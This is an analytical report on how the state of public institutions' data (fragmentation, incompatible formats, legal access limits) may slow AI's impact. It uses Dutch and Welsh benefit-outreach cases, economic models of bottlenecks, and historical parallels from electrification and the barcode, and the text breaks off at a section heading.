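# Data readiness in public institutions and the speed of AI's impact on society

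## What data readiness means and what it could slow

Institutional data readiness is the extent to which an institution has its data in digital form, can find and combine it, and may lawfully use it for a given purpose. The idea comes up in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because hospitals, welfare agencies and other public bodies keep many of the records that AI would need to change health care, benefits and administration. Those records are often split across separate systems, stored in incompatible formats or restricted by law. Whether this slows the spread of AI, and for how long, depends partly on what each use requires.

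### A benefit that people do not claim

The Dutch Social Insurance Bank (SVB), which pays the state pension, also pays a top-up called the AIO to older people with a small pension or none. In 2018 about 30 percent of people entitled to the AIO did not use it, according to the explanatory memorandum to a recent Dutch bill (Tweede Kamer, *Memorie van toelichting*, 2025). Frey, writing for the OECD, puts non-use at around 34 percent for France's minimum income benefit and around 20 percent for the Earned Income Tax Credit, the main American benefit for low-income working families. AI looks well suited to finding these people. A model could estimate how likely each resident is to have an unclaimed benefit, and staff could write to those with the highest scores. Governments are already moving in that direction, with or without AI. Adams, also writing for the OECD, describes member countries that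 increasingly use data to tell vulnerable groups which benefits they can claim.

The SVB cannot tell from its own files who qualifies for the AIO, because eligibility depends on a person's other income and savings. Another agency, the UWV, which runs employee insurance, holds much of the income data. Keeping records about the same person in separate, unconnected systems is an example of data fragmentation. Under a temporary regulation of 2022, the SVB compared its files with the UWV's for a group of 1,000 people and approached those who seemed to be missing out. Twenty-eight households received support. But when staff made contact, they found that 75 percent of the potential target group did not meet the conditions, and the ministry concluded that better targeting would need more current income and wealth data. A more sophisticated model than this simple file comparison would have had the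 same problem, because it could only estimate someone's savings, and confirming eligibility requires a record of them.

Two bodies that agree to exchange files may still hold the same information in different structures, codes or file types, a problem called format heterogeneity. Policy in Practice's *Unlocking government's data treasure troves to prevent hardship* quotes Britain's National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, which found more than 20 different identifiers in use across 10 government bodies. Departments told the auditors that 60 to 80 percent of time went on cleaning and merging data. Policy in Practice has a commercial interest because it sells software for this problem, but the figures are the auditors'. Its own customers had a milder version of the problem. The Welsh Government's *Review of the Local Authority Data-Led Benefit Take-Up Pilot in Wales* (2026) found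 that when Welsh councils began to use the company's Low Income Family Tracker (LIFT), a tool for finding unclaimed benefits, some staff were unsure which variables to send. They had to identify the right reports and unique identifiers, sometimes over several rounds.

Dutch agencies may already exchange whatever data they need for their statutory tasks, and once a person applies for a benefit, agencies must reuse data that the government holds. Before a person applies, however, agencies mostly have no explicit power to seek out likely claimants, and therefore none to process personal data for that purpose. This is a legal access barrier, meaning a law, contract or consent rule that forbids or delays a technically possible use of data. The bill would remove part of it. According to a summary by the government's legal adviser, the Raad van State (2025), agencies could use their own records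 for outreach directly, but could use other bodies' records only where a further decree allows it.

The government announced the reform in December 2022, and the lower house approved the bill almost four years later, on 29 September 2026. According to Enneking's *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening* (2026), it will let municipalities exchange information with the tax authority, among others. The minister found one-off money to start outreach on general social assistance in 2027 only days before the vote, according to a letter published by 1848.nl as *Dekking proactieve dienstverlening (algemene bijstand)* (2026).

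### Readiness belongs to a purpose

These obstacles correspond to the three parts of the definition. Data must exist in digital form, which it largely did here. Staff must be able to find and combine it, which fragmentation and inconsistent formats make harder. The law must also permit the use. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list of 13 data-related challenges drawn from 43 studies, but three parts are enough to identify what is missing in a given case.

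A single readiness score for the SVB would mislead, however, because permission to use a record can depend on timing and purpose even when the files and software are the same. The same income record may be ready when a pensioner applies for the AIO but off limits the day before. The bill also restricts data by purpose, so an agency that receives data from another body for outreach may not then use it to enforce the rules against claimants. Edgar Mulder, a member of parliament, proposed an amendment to allow that. In a letter available from 1848.nl as *Appreciatie amendement van het lid Edgar Mulder ter vervanging van nr. 37* (2026), the minister advised against the amendment, arguing that outreach and enforcement are different purposes.

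What institutions do can also differ from what the law clearly allows. The UWV already attaches an application for an income supplement to some claims for unemployment benefit. An earlier assessment found that the legal basis for the data processing was not clear enough, but the government tolerated the practice for the time being because it helped people. A forecaster who read only the statute would have counted that use as blocked.

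A related term is interoperability, the ability of separate systems to exchange and use data without anyone re-entering it. Digital Government Hub's *Advancing Data Interoperability for Public Benefits Delivery* uses the word more broadly and distinguishes it from two earlier steps, sharing (gaining access to a database) and integration (cleaning and matching its data). Interoperability in this sense begins when a programme uses the joined data to deliver benefits, and many efforts stall before that point.

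### Three kinds of AI use

Since readiness belongs to a purpose, it helps to sort uses of AI by the data they need.

A *general-assistant use* needs no institutional data. For example, a caseworker might ask a chatbot to explain a regulation, translate a leaflet or make a draft letter easier to read. The chatbot would work just as well if the agency kept all its records on paper, though privacy or procurement rules may still limit its use.

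A *document use* applies AI to material the user already has. Examples include summarizing a long case file and drafting a clinical note from a conversation between doctor and patient. The material has to be in a form the software can process, and the law has to allow the tool to read it, but nobody has to match it with another institution's records first.

A *linked-record use* works only if someone can join records from several systems or organizations. Examples are the search for unclaimed AIO and a hospital's attempt to predict which patients will return within a month, if many of them return to a different hospital.

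The sorting only loosely matches the more familiar division between predictive and generative AI. Predictive models are trained on structured records and give a score or classification, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Generative models produce text or other content and can work from unstructured documents or speech. Predictive models depend more on well-ordered records, and generative models account for most general-assistant and document uses. But a predictive model may need only one hospital's laboratory results, while a generative assistant that answers questions about a patient's whole history may need records from five clinics.

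Two kinds of data recur in the evidence. An electronic health record (EHR), which some older studies call an electronic medical record (EMR), is a patient's medical record that a hospital or practice keeps in software. Open-government data is government data published in machine-readable form for anyone to reuse for free. Much of the best evidence concerns hospitals, many of them private, especially in the United States. This report includes private hospitals because they serve a public function and face the same problems with records as public ones.

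### From invention to impact

Claims about how quickly AI will arrive often mix up four events. *Invention* is when a working system first exists. *Adoption* is when an organisation decides to acquire the system, or first uses it. *Intensive use* is when staff come to rely on it for much of their routine work. *Impact* is when something changes for patients, claimants or taxpayers.

The Welsh pilot passed through all four stages at different dates. LIFT existed before the pilot began. The Welsh Government paid for licences for 12 councils from January 2025, so a survey that February could have counted 12 adopters, although none could open the platform until they gained access between April and July. Of the nine councils that the evaluators classified, four had made the tool part of regular operations near the end of the pilot, three used it under strain and two were still in the early stages.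 Impact was harder to find. Claims and awards for Pension Credit, the benefit that most councils targeted first, followed much the same trend in participating and non-participating councils up to November 2025. The councils reported that each campaign reached 100 to 250 households and that about 15 percent of those received an award. This is roughly 20 awards per council per campaign, too few to move the national figures.

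General-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing can be used across most of the economy, but their full benefits come only after users reorganise, so there is typically a long gap between adoption and impact. Economists call the work each user does to adapt such a technology to its own circumstances co-invention. Several Welsh councils, for example, had to create posts and recruit people before they could do much with a finished product.

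### Later, slower or lower

The spread of a technology among its possible users over time is its diffusion. Plotted as a share of those users, it usually follows an S: a few pioneers, then a steep middle, then a long levelling-off as the last users come in. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid seed across American states and farming districts, and it remains the classic study. The usual formula is the logistic curve (the Bass model, a close relative, separates adopters who act independently from those who imitate):

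P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here P(t) is the share using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling the share approaches in the long run, b is the slope, and m is the midpoint, when use reaches half the ceiling. One measure of speed is the time use takes to climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. If s is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, the formula rearranges to b(t − m) = ln(s/(1 − s)). This equals −ln 9 at 10 percent and ln 9 at 90 percent, so the climb takes 2 ln 9 / b, or about 4.4/b. If b is 0.44 per year, the climb takes ten years, and doubling b cuts that to five.

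Griliches (1960) explained that the method is attractive because it summarises a large body of data in three numbers: the origin, or start date, the slope and the ceiling. In a lecture on the same study, Stokey (2018) dates the origin to when use reaches 10 percent. Each number can have its own cause. Griliches attributed differences in origin to how long breeders took to develop hybrids suited to an area and how long seed producers took to enter it. Farmers in a late district may have been as willing as any others to plant hybrids, but they had no suitable seed to buy.

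Poor data readiness can therefore make AI use start later, grow more slowly, or stop growing at a lower level. A missing legal power, as in the Dutch case, would mainly delay the start. Incompatible formats would slow growth if every institution had to repeat the same cleaning work. A permanent ban on joining certain records would limit how far use could grow, since some institutions or cases would stay out of reach.

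The difference matters a great deal to a forecast, but early figures may not show it. Suppose that without any barrier, 80 percent of institutions would eventually adopt a tool. Adoption would reach half that ceiling in year 5 and take five years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of it. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time. All the numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Share of institutions using the tool | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
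|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 40% | 79% | 80% |
| Start three years later | 5% | 68% | 80% |
| Same start, half the slope | 20% | 60% | 77% |
| Half the ceiling | 20% | 40% | 40% |

At year 5, the halved slope and the halved ceiling both give 20 percent. By year 15, the halved slope has nearly caught up with the unobstructed case, but the halved ceiling never will. The late start is furthest behind at year 5, but its gap has closed by year 15.

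The ceiling on adoption can also change. Early tractors could not drive between rows of growing corn without crushing the plants, so corn growers could not replace their horses with one at any price. A more versatile design in the 1930s made that possible. An observer in 1925 might have thought grain farms were the whole market. Similarly, a low ceiling on some use of AI may reflect what tools can do with messy records at the time, and better tools or a new law could raise it.

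### Rate limiter or companion

A rate limiter is the step that sets the speed of a whole process, so speeding up the other steps adds little. Poor data could limit AI adoption in public institutions this way, or poor data and slow adoption could share a cause. Institutions with little money or weak management tend to have untidy records and to buy new technology late, so the two would occur together even if tidying the records did not speed up adoption.

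Non-use of the ordinary Dutch state pension was 0.04 percent in 2017, against 30 percent for the AIO, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of data readiness. For the state pension, the SVB needs little more than a date of birth and a record of residence, and it writes to people about four months before they reach pension age. The AIO, unlike the state pension, has a means test, which requires outside records and also puts people off through complexity, stigma and fear of having to pay money back.

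Better evidence would come from cases where only the data conditions change. The best source is a natural experiment, in which a law or event, rather than the researcher, determines which groups face the change. If institutions that gain access to data then adopt AI faster than similar ones that do not, access was limiting them. The Dutch bill may provide such a test, because agencies need a further decree to do outreach using other bodies' records but not their own. The agencies and much of the management are the same in both cases.

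Comparing the three kinds of AI use within a single institution is another way to check whether bad data is slowing adoption. Bad data should slow linked-record uses most, document uses less, and general-assistant uses not at all. An institution that is slow to adopt all three probably has some other problem, such as a lack of money, staff or interest.

In Wales, set-up took almost five months on average, mainly because of data-protection approvals, but data conditions explain much less of what happened afterwards. The most successful councils had gone through an onboarding as complex as the others'. The councils that struggled did so largely because of staff shortages, changes of leadership and drawn-out internal discussion, although doubts about data quality also slowed some of them. Even after the records were joined, someone still had to write the letters, visit people at home and persuade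 them that the offer was genuine. The councils had volunteered for the pilot and the evaluators could follow them for less than a year of use, so this is weak evidence about the long run. It is consistent with data readiness limiting the pace for the first few months and something else limiting it after that.

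## How a slow input holds back a fast technology

Set-up took the Welsh councils almost five months on average, during which a finished tool produced nothing. How much such a delay matters depends on how large a part of the work the slow step is, and on whether staff can get a usable answer some other way. Both factors can be described precisely using economic theory.

### A process that waits for data

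Suppose a hospital needs ten days to answer a question about its patients. Analysts work for eight of those days and spend the other two waiting for records from another clinic. An AI system that makes the analysis ten times faster cuts the eight days to 0.8 but leaves the wait alone, so the answer arrives after 2.8 days and the whole process is about 3.6 times faster. If the analysis took no time at all, the hospital would still wait two days, and the process would be only five times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor k, then

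overall speed-up = 1 / (p/k + (1 − p))

which here is 1/(0.08 + 0.2). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 used the argument to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

Waiting took up 20 percent of the original ten days but takes up 71 percent of the remaining 2.8, so it is now the main limit on speed. Making the analysis another ten times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8, while halving the wait would raise it to 5.6. Before the hospital had AI, halving the analysis time would have helped far more than halving the wait, so a manager who bought faster analysis first made the right choice.

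How much AI speeds up a job depends heavily on the share of time spent preparing data. If cleaning and merging data take 60 to 80 percent of the time, as in the British departments mentioned earlier, and AI does everything else instantly, the whole job gets done only 1.25 to 1.7 times as fast. If AI could do the cleaning too, most of the job would speed up.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the task stays the same. Staff waiting for permission to use one file can often work on another, so the wait may delay every answer without greatly reducing the number of answers in a year. Cleaning inconsistent files, however, takes up working hours. Legal access barriers therefore tend to cause delay, while inconsistent formats tend to add work. The hospital could also change the task by using only its own records and accepting a rougher answer.

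### Whether analysis can replace the missing input

How far a rougher answer will do is a question about substitution. Economists usually express it with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Let A be the amount of analysis and D the supply of usable data, both equal to 1 today, and let a be the weight on analysis. Output is

Y = [a·A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)·D^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

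The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that users choose when their relative price changes by 1 percent. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of data limits output however much analysis users add. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough analysis can raise output without limit even if the data never improve. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes A^a × D^(1−a), which also has no upper limit.

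The hospital calculation is a special case of this function. With a = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the exponents become −1 and the function reduces to 1/(0.8/A + 0.2/D), where A and D are the speeds of the two steps. The next table keeps the weight of 0.8 and the fixed data supply but changes σ.

| Elasticity σ | Output with ten times the analysis | Output with unlimited analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
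| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 43 |
| 1 | 6.3 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 7.5 | no ceiling |

With ten times the analysis, elasticities of 0.5 and 0.7 give fairly similar results, so a forecaster with a few years of noisy data could easily confuse them. But with unlimited analysis, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a fivefold gain, while 0.7 gives a 43-fold gain.

The elasticity can differ between uses of AI in the same institution. For the Dutch AIO, an estimate of a pensioner's savings may be good enough to decide whom to write to, but not to pay the benefit. The elasticity is therefore higher for outreach than for payment, even though the agency, files and model are the same.

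### Weak links

Economists call a task that holds back everything depending on it a weak link. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. The fullest application of this idea to AI is *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026). It models the economy as a large set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them, so every task is essential. Even if the economy produced infinite amounts of every task but one, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

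In the model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms automate a task when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as productivity in the task grows at the pace of machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, task for task, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour.

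Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if American firms had never automated another task after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. About 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines did little on their own, and most growth came from giving machines more tasks. The size of the estimate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic", and they label the paper preliminary.

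Computing is a simpler example. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of national income should have grown as it became abundant. Jones and Tonetti show that the share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. An elasticity of substitution below 1 would imply such a fall. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that desktop machines have roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive.

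If AI continues past patterns, growth in the model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite in about 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes more generally that growth will not speed up much until the vast majority of weak links are gone. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and the AI industry's large ones to this idea.

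The model's weak links are tasks done by people, who improve slowly, and it does not include data readiness. The closest equivalents in a public institution are tasks such as matching identifiers, negotiating a data-sharing agreement, or finding the colleague who knows what a field in an old database means. Each task holds back uses that depend on linked records only for as long as people have to do it. The model shows what follows if AI cannot take over such tasks, but not whether it can.

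### A bottleneck where the data were ready

Programming is a useful check because its raw material, code, is in unusually good order. Code is digital and machine-readable, and developers normally have the right to open it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, through three generations of AI tools. The first completed lines as developers typed, the next edited code alongside them, and the latest worked on assigned tasks alone. They compared each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier.

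With all three generations in use, lines of code grew to about 17 times the earlier level, while commits (recorded batches of changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing proposed changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort.

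The gains may shrink again after release. Four large app marketplaces had more new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users needed time to find them.

The study has limits that matter for hospitals and agencies. It compares developers who chose to adopt with others who had not, so the groups may still differ despite the matching. It covers mainly public projects and leaves out software that companies write for internal use. Demirer and colleagues also warn that the size of the effects may not carry over to other fields.

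Even so, the result complicates forecasts that blame slow progress on data alone. Most of the gain disappeared between writing and release even though the files were well ordered and accessible, so an agency that joined all its records would probably meet another bottleneck. Better models did increase releases, however. Automatic completion alone raised them by about 10 percent, while the three generations together raised them by 30 percent, and the gains in the study followed the timing of major model launches.

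### Gains that arrive after the accounts record a loss

Some of the slowness may come from how statisticians count investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, begins with complementary investment, the spending on skills, processes and data without which a new technology yields little. Much of this spending creates nothing physical, and national accounts often don't record it as investment, so they include the cost of the work but not the asset it builds.

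A hypothetical agency has 100 staff and decides 1,000 cases a week, or ten per person. For two years it moves ten people to cleaning and linking records, and the other 90 decide 900 cases a week. Measured productivity falls to nine cases per person, a figure that leaves out the value of the better records. In the third year the ten return to casework, the linked records speed up everyone's work, and the agency decides 1,200 cases a week, or 12 per person. That is a third more than the year before but only a fifth more than at the start, and part of the gain is the return on two years of unrecorded work. Measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting level, roughly in the shape of a J.

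Counting the intangible investments that accompany computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. Many statistical agencies value some public services at what they cost to provide, so national figures may show neither the dip in productivity nor the recovery. A forecaster would need counts of cases, patients or payments to see them.

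The J-curve and the weak link can both produce years of flat results. A weak link holds output down for as long as the scarce input stays scarce, while the J-curve describes a period in which someone is working to make it less scarce. Spending helps to tell them apart. An agency with flat output may be in the dip of the J-curve if it has a large team repairing its records. If nobody is working on the records, the agency has no investment under way that could lead to a later rise.

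### Institutions as the speed limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. AI methods, the products firms build from them, and the adoption of those products each move at their own pace, so rapid progress in methods does not translate into rapid impact.

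Users adopt new methods late where mistakes can do serious harm. Of about 50 applications that predict individual outcomes to guide decisions, such as risk scores for crime or child maltreatment, most use statistical techniques that are decades old. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, sold a sepsis model that did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The hospitals had plenty of digital data, but one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model had learned partly from doctors' response to the disease.

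Organisations also take time to change their routines. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Electrification, their main historical parallel, brought gains only after factory owners redesigned their buildings and the work inside them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to learn how to apply AI separately in each sector, and for complex tasks in each organisation. Organisations may also not want to give sensitive data to AI companies, and rules in fields such as health care may limit what they can share. That slows the exchange of lessons between institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend public investment in digitisation and open government data, which private firms tend to neglect because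 everyone can benefit from them.

The essay asserts its decades-long timescale more than it derives it, relying mostly on analogies with earlier technologies, and its adoption figures are now more than two years old. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) clarifies that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) adds that the framework holds unless and until a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI.

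The newest version of the argument, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), gives more weight to the technology. It calls advanced AI transformative and expects capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still holds that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than progress in capabilities will. It also criticises people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials slow down new drugs, for example, the next question is whether regulators could make the trials faster. By the same reasoning, a forecast about health records has to allow for the possibility that someone will fix them.

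### An AI that brings its own complement

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks this explanation blames institutions for the failings of the technology. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because the models could not provide humanlike labour, not because their management was stodgy. In the podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel called the appeal to slow diffusion "cope".

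Patel argues that an AI as capable as a skilled worker should be easier for a company to absorb than a new employee. Companies hire people all the time, and skilled immigrants, an example Patel takes from the researcher Steven Byrnes, fit into an unfamiliar economy almost at once. The AI could read all of a firm's messages and shared files in minutes and acquire what the firm's other AI workers had learned. The employer would also avoid the risk of hiring a stranger, because it could run another copy of a model it had already tested. Firms would gladly pay trillions of dollars a year for such workers. In December 2025, AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude smaller, which Patel took as a sign that the models were much less capable than human knowledge workers.

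An AI that can prepare data supplies the input that its own analysis depends on in the production function. If it can find the right file, work out what the columns mean and reconcile two sets of codes, the data work that held analysis back also speeds up, and the limit on output rises. Tests of how well current systems prepare data come later in the report.

The hiring comparison also shows that Patel's argument, though strong where the problem is disorder within one institution's files, is much weaker where the problem is legal access. New employees fit in quickly because the employer gives them a password and the right to use it. Without the legal power to do so, a new employee at the Dutch Social Insurance Bank, however clever, could not search another agency's income records for pensioners who had not applied, and neither could an equally clever machine. AI might still help indirectly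 with legal barriers, by drafting agreements and privacy assessments, or by making the forbidden use so valuable that lawmakers act sooner. But the Dutch bill took almost four years from announcement to approval in the lower house, and drafting was only part of that.

Patel has since changed position on timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel wrote that, earlier in the year, superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because AI advanced so fast in mathematics and because AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a machine can check. Patel's diagnosis of current models has changed less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel said that missing learning abilities still make the models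 less productive, and that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem could not take over as Patel's video editor.

The two sides agree on more than the word "cope" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor stress unwritten organisational knowledge, and Patel stresses nearly the same thing, the skills and context that workers pick up on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a fact about organisations that no better model will quickly change, while Patel thinks a sufficiently capable AI would learn it as a new employee does.

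### What each side expects of data-poor institutions

If institutions determine how fast AI spreads, better models will do little for AI uses that need linked records in places where data is scattered or restricted. The gap between these places and well-organised ones should last, and may widen as the latter benefit from each new model. Uptake in a hospital with poor data should jump after a merger of record systems, a new budget or a change in the law. General assistants and document tools could still spread quickly in such places.

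Patel's view implies that the gap should narrow with each generation of models, because the most disordered institutions have the most to gain from an AI that can handle disorder. Their uptake should follow model releases, and once models were good enough, the three kinds of use would arrive close together, except where laws affected the timing. A hospital that spent heavily on cleaning its records today would be paying for work that software will soon do cheaply. The J-curve implies that the hospital should spend the money, because it might look worse than its neighbours for several years and then overtake them.

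Much of this evidence will take years to arrive, but a forecaster can already assess a single case by asking whether a competent outsider could do the job with plenty of time and the same access to the institution's records as the AI system. If the outsider could and the AI cannot, the AI lacks a capability. If the outsider would also fail, because the records do not exist or the law keeps them closed, a more capable model will not solve the problem by itself. Most cases will involve both problems, in proportions that change as models improve.

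### The size of the elasticity

Much in the theory depends on σ, and economists disagree about its value. Jones and Tonetti support their value of 0.3 with estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in general, citing a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and recent studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model, these estimates are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can replace labour more easily when they can move tasks from people to machines.

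*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, replies that many bottleneck arguments may need a lower elasticity than economists often report. It adds that large gains are possible even if regulation or taste keeps parts of the economy in human hands. The table above helps explain why, since an elasticity of 0.7 caps output at 43 times today's level. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

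The old estimates may also not apply to AI. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), those estimates describe how firms replace workers with traditional capital, such as machines and buildings. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses an elasticity of 2 between AI and labour in its baseline. That does not necessarily contradict Jones and Tonetti, since AI could replace people easily within a task while the tasks remained poor substitutes for each other. The 0.25 from Demirer and colleagues does come from actual AI use, but it describes software developers between 2022 and 2026, when their employers had had little time to reorganise.

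None of these numbers measures how far analysis can replace a missing or inaccessible record. That elasticity, σ, probably differs between uses, and it could rise as models get better at inferring what a missing record would have contained. In the earlier example, with analysis already ten times faster, doubling the supply of usable data would raise output by 94 percent if σ were 0.3 and by 6 percent if it were 2.

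## Electricity, barcodes and computers

The production function in the previous section does not show how many years a scarce input stays scarce. To estimate that, forecasters have to look at earlier technologies, and economists have dated the spread of several. In each case, a working technology existed long before most of its possible users had it. The reasons for the delay differed, and only some involved data.

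### Factories built for steam

In 1900, about twenty years after the first practical light bulbs and central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and 3 percent of homes had electric light. Neither share reached half until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David described this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which Pethokoukis quotes at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023). David wanted to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity, and pointed out that 1900 was as long after Edison's lamp as 1990 was after the first microprocessors.

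*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Devine (1983) gives 78 percent for 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent and a slope of 0.15 per year passes close to these points. On that curve, electric motors took about twenty years from their first factory use to reach 10 percent of factory power, and nearly thirty more to reach 90 percent.

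David's explanation was that owners could not profitably replace factories that still worked. A steam-powered factory had a central engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, many owners only replaced the engine with an electric motor. Others used "group drive", in which each motor turned a shaft for one group of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order the work required. A change in one department also no longer stopped the whole plant. Architects and engineers had to work out the details industry by industry, and training enough people to do this took years.

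After about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright credit both electric motors and the economic conditions that helped the redesign of factories spread. Electricity prices had fallen sharply in real terms since the mid-1910s. The end of mass immigration from Europe had helped to push real industrial wages 50 to 70 percent above their level of a decade earlier, and firms were already investing heavily in new plants.

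### The average wait

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, applied the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years and the same shortening over time.

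These lags measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, so they show how late the S-curve starts, not how steeply it climbs. They are averages that include poor countries, so a hospital system in a rich country should expect a shorter wait. A technology's arrival also doesn't determine how widely it will be used. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri) reports that rich and poor countries have converged in when they adopt technologies but diverged in how widely they use them.

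*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that the ranking of countries by adoption is very similar across technologies, so a country that is late with one tends to be late with others. That suggests general causes, such as income or education, more than obstacles specific to each technology, and it strengthens the earlier suspicion that untidy records and slow AI adoption share a cause. The paper also finds that the logistic S-curve no longer fits once a study measures how much people use a technology, and not only how many have it. The curve for factory motors above is a rough summary, since it rests on only a few points.

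### A code that shops could not yet read

The barcode is the closest precedent for a shared data format. Equipment makers began developing electronic checkouts with grocery chains before a common product code existed. RCA worked with Kroger, and Sylvania worked with Stop & Shop. A history by the Richmond Fed identifies the lack of a standard code as the obstacle.

Food manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers designed the Universal Product Code (UPC) in the early 1970s, with no government oversight. According to Basker and Simcoe's *Upstream, Downstream* (2020), the code consisted of two five-digit numbers. An industry council sold the first to each member firm for a one-time fee, which ranged from a couple of hundred dollars to more than $10,000 depending on the firm's revenue. The firm assigned the second to each of its products. A shop's computer matched the two numbers to a product and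 a price.

Barcodes were useless until shops had scanners, and scanners were of little use until most products carried barcodes. The council estimated that the system needed codes on 75 percent of grocery labels and scanners in 8,000 supermarkets to reach critical mass. The code's designers expected retailers to gain most, but manufacturers had to redesign their labels and sometimes buy more precise printing equipment. Manufacturers took part anyway, partly because they feared that each large chain would otherwise impose its own symbol.

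Manufacturers adopted barcodes much faster than stores adopted scanners. By mid-1975, half of the items in a supermarket, by volume, carried a code, and thirty stores could scan them. A year later, 4,412 manufacturers had registered and 78 stores had scanners. More than 90 percent of grocery products had barcodes by 1980, but scanner purchases did not accelerate until around 1981. In 1984, about 10,000 stores had scanners, roughly 8 percent of American grocery stores.

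Cost explains much of the difference. One registration covered up to 100,000 products, while an early scanning system for a supermarket with several checkouts cost about $300,000 in 1982 dollars. A 1980 measure of the grocery trade's data readiness would have been above 90 percent, but four years later more than nine in ten stores still had no scanner. Many of those were small shops, however, and the council had probably met its target of 8,000 supermarkets.

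### Did codes attract scanners, and scanners codes?

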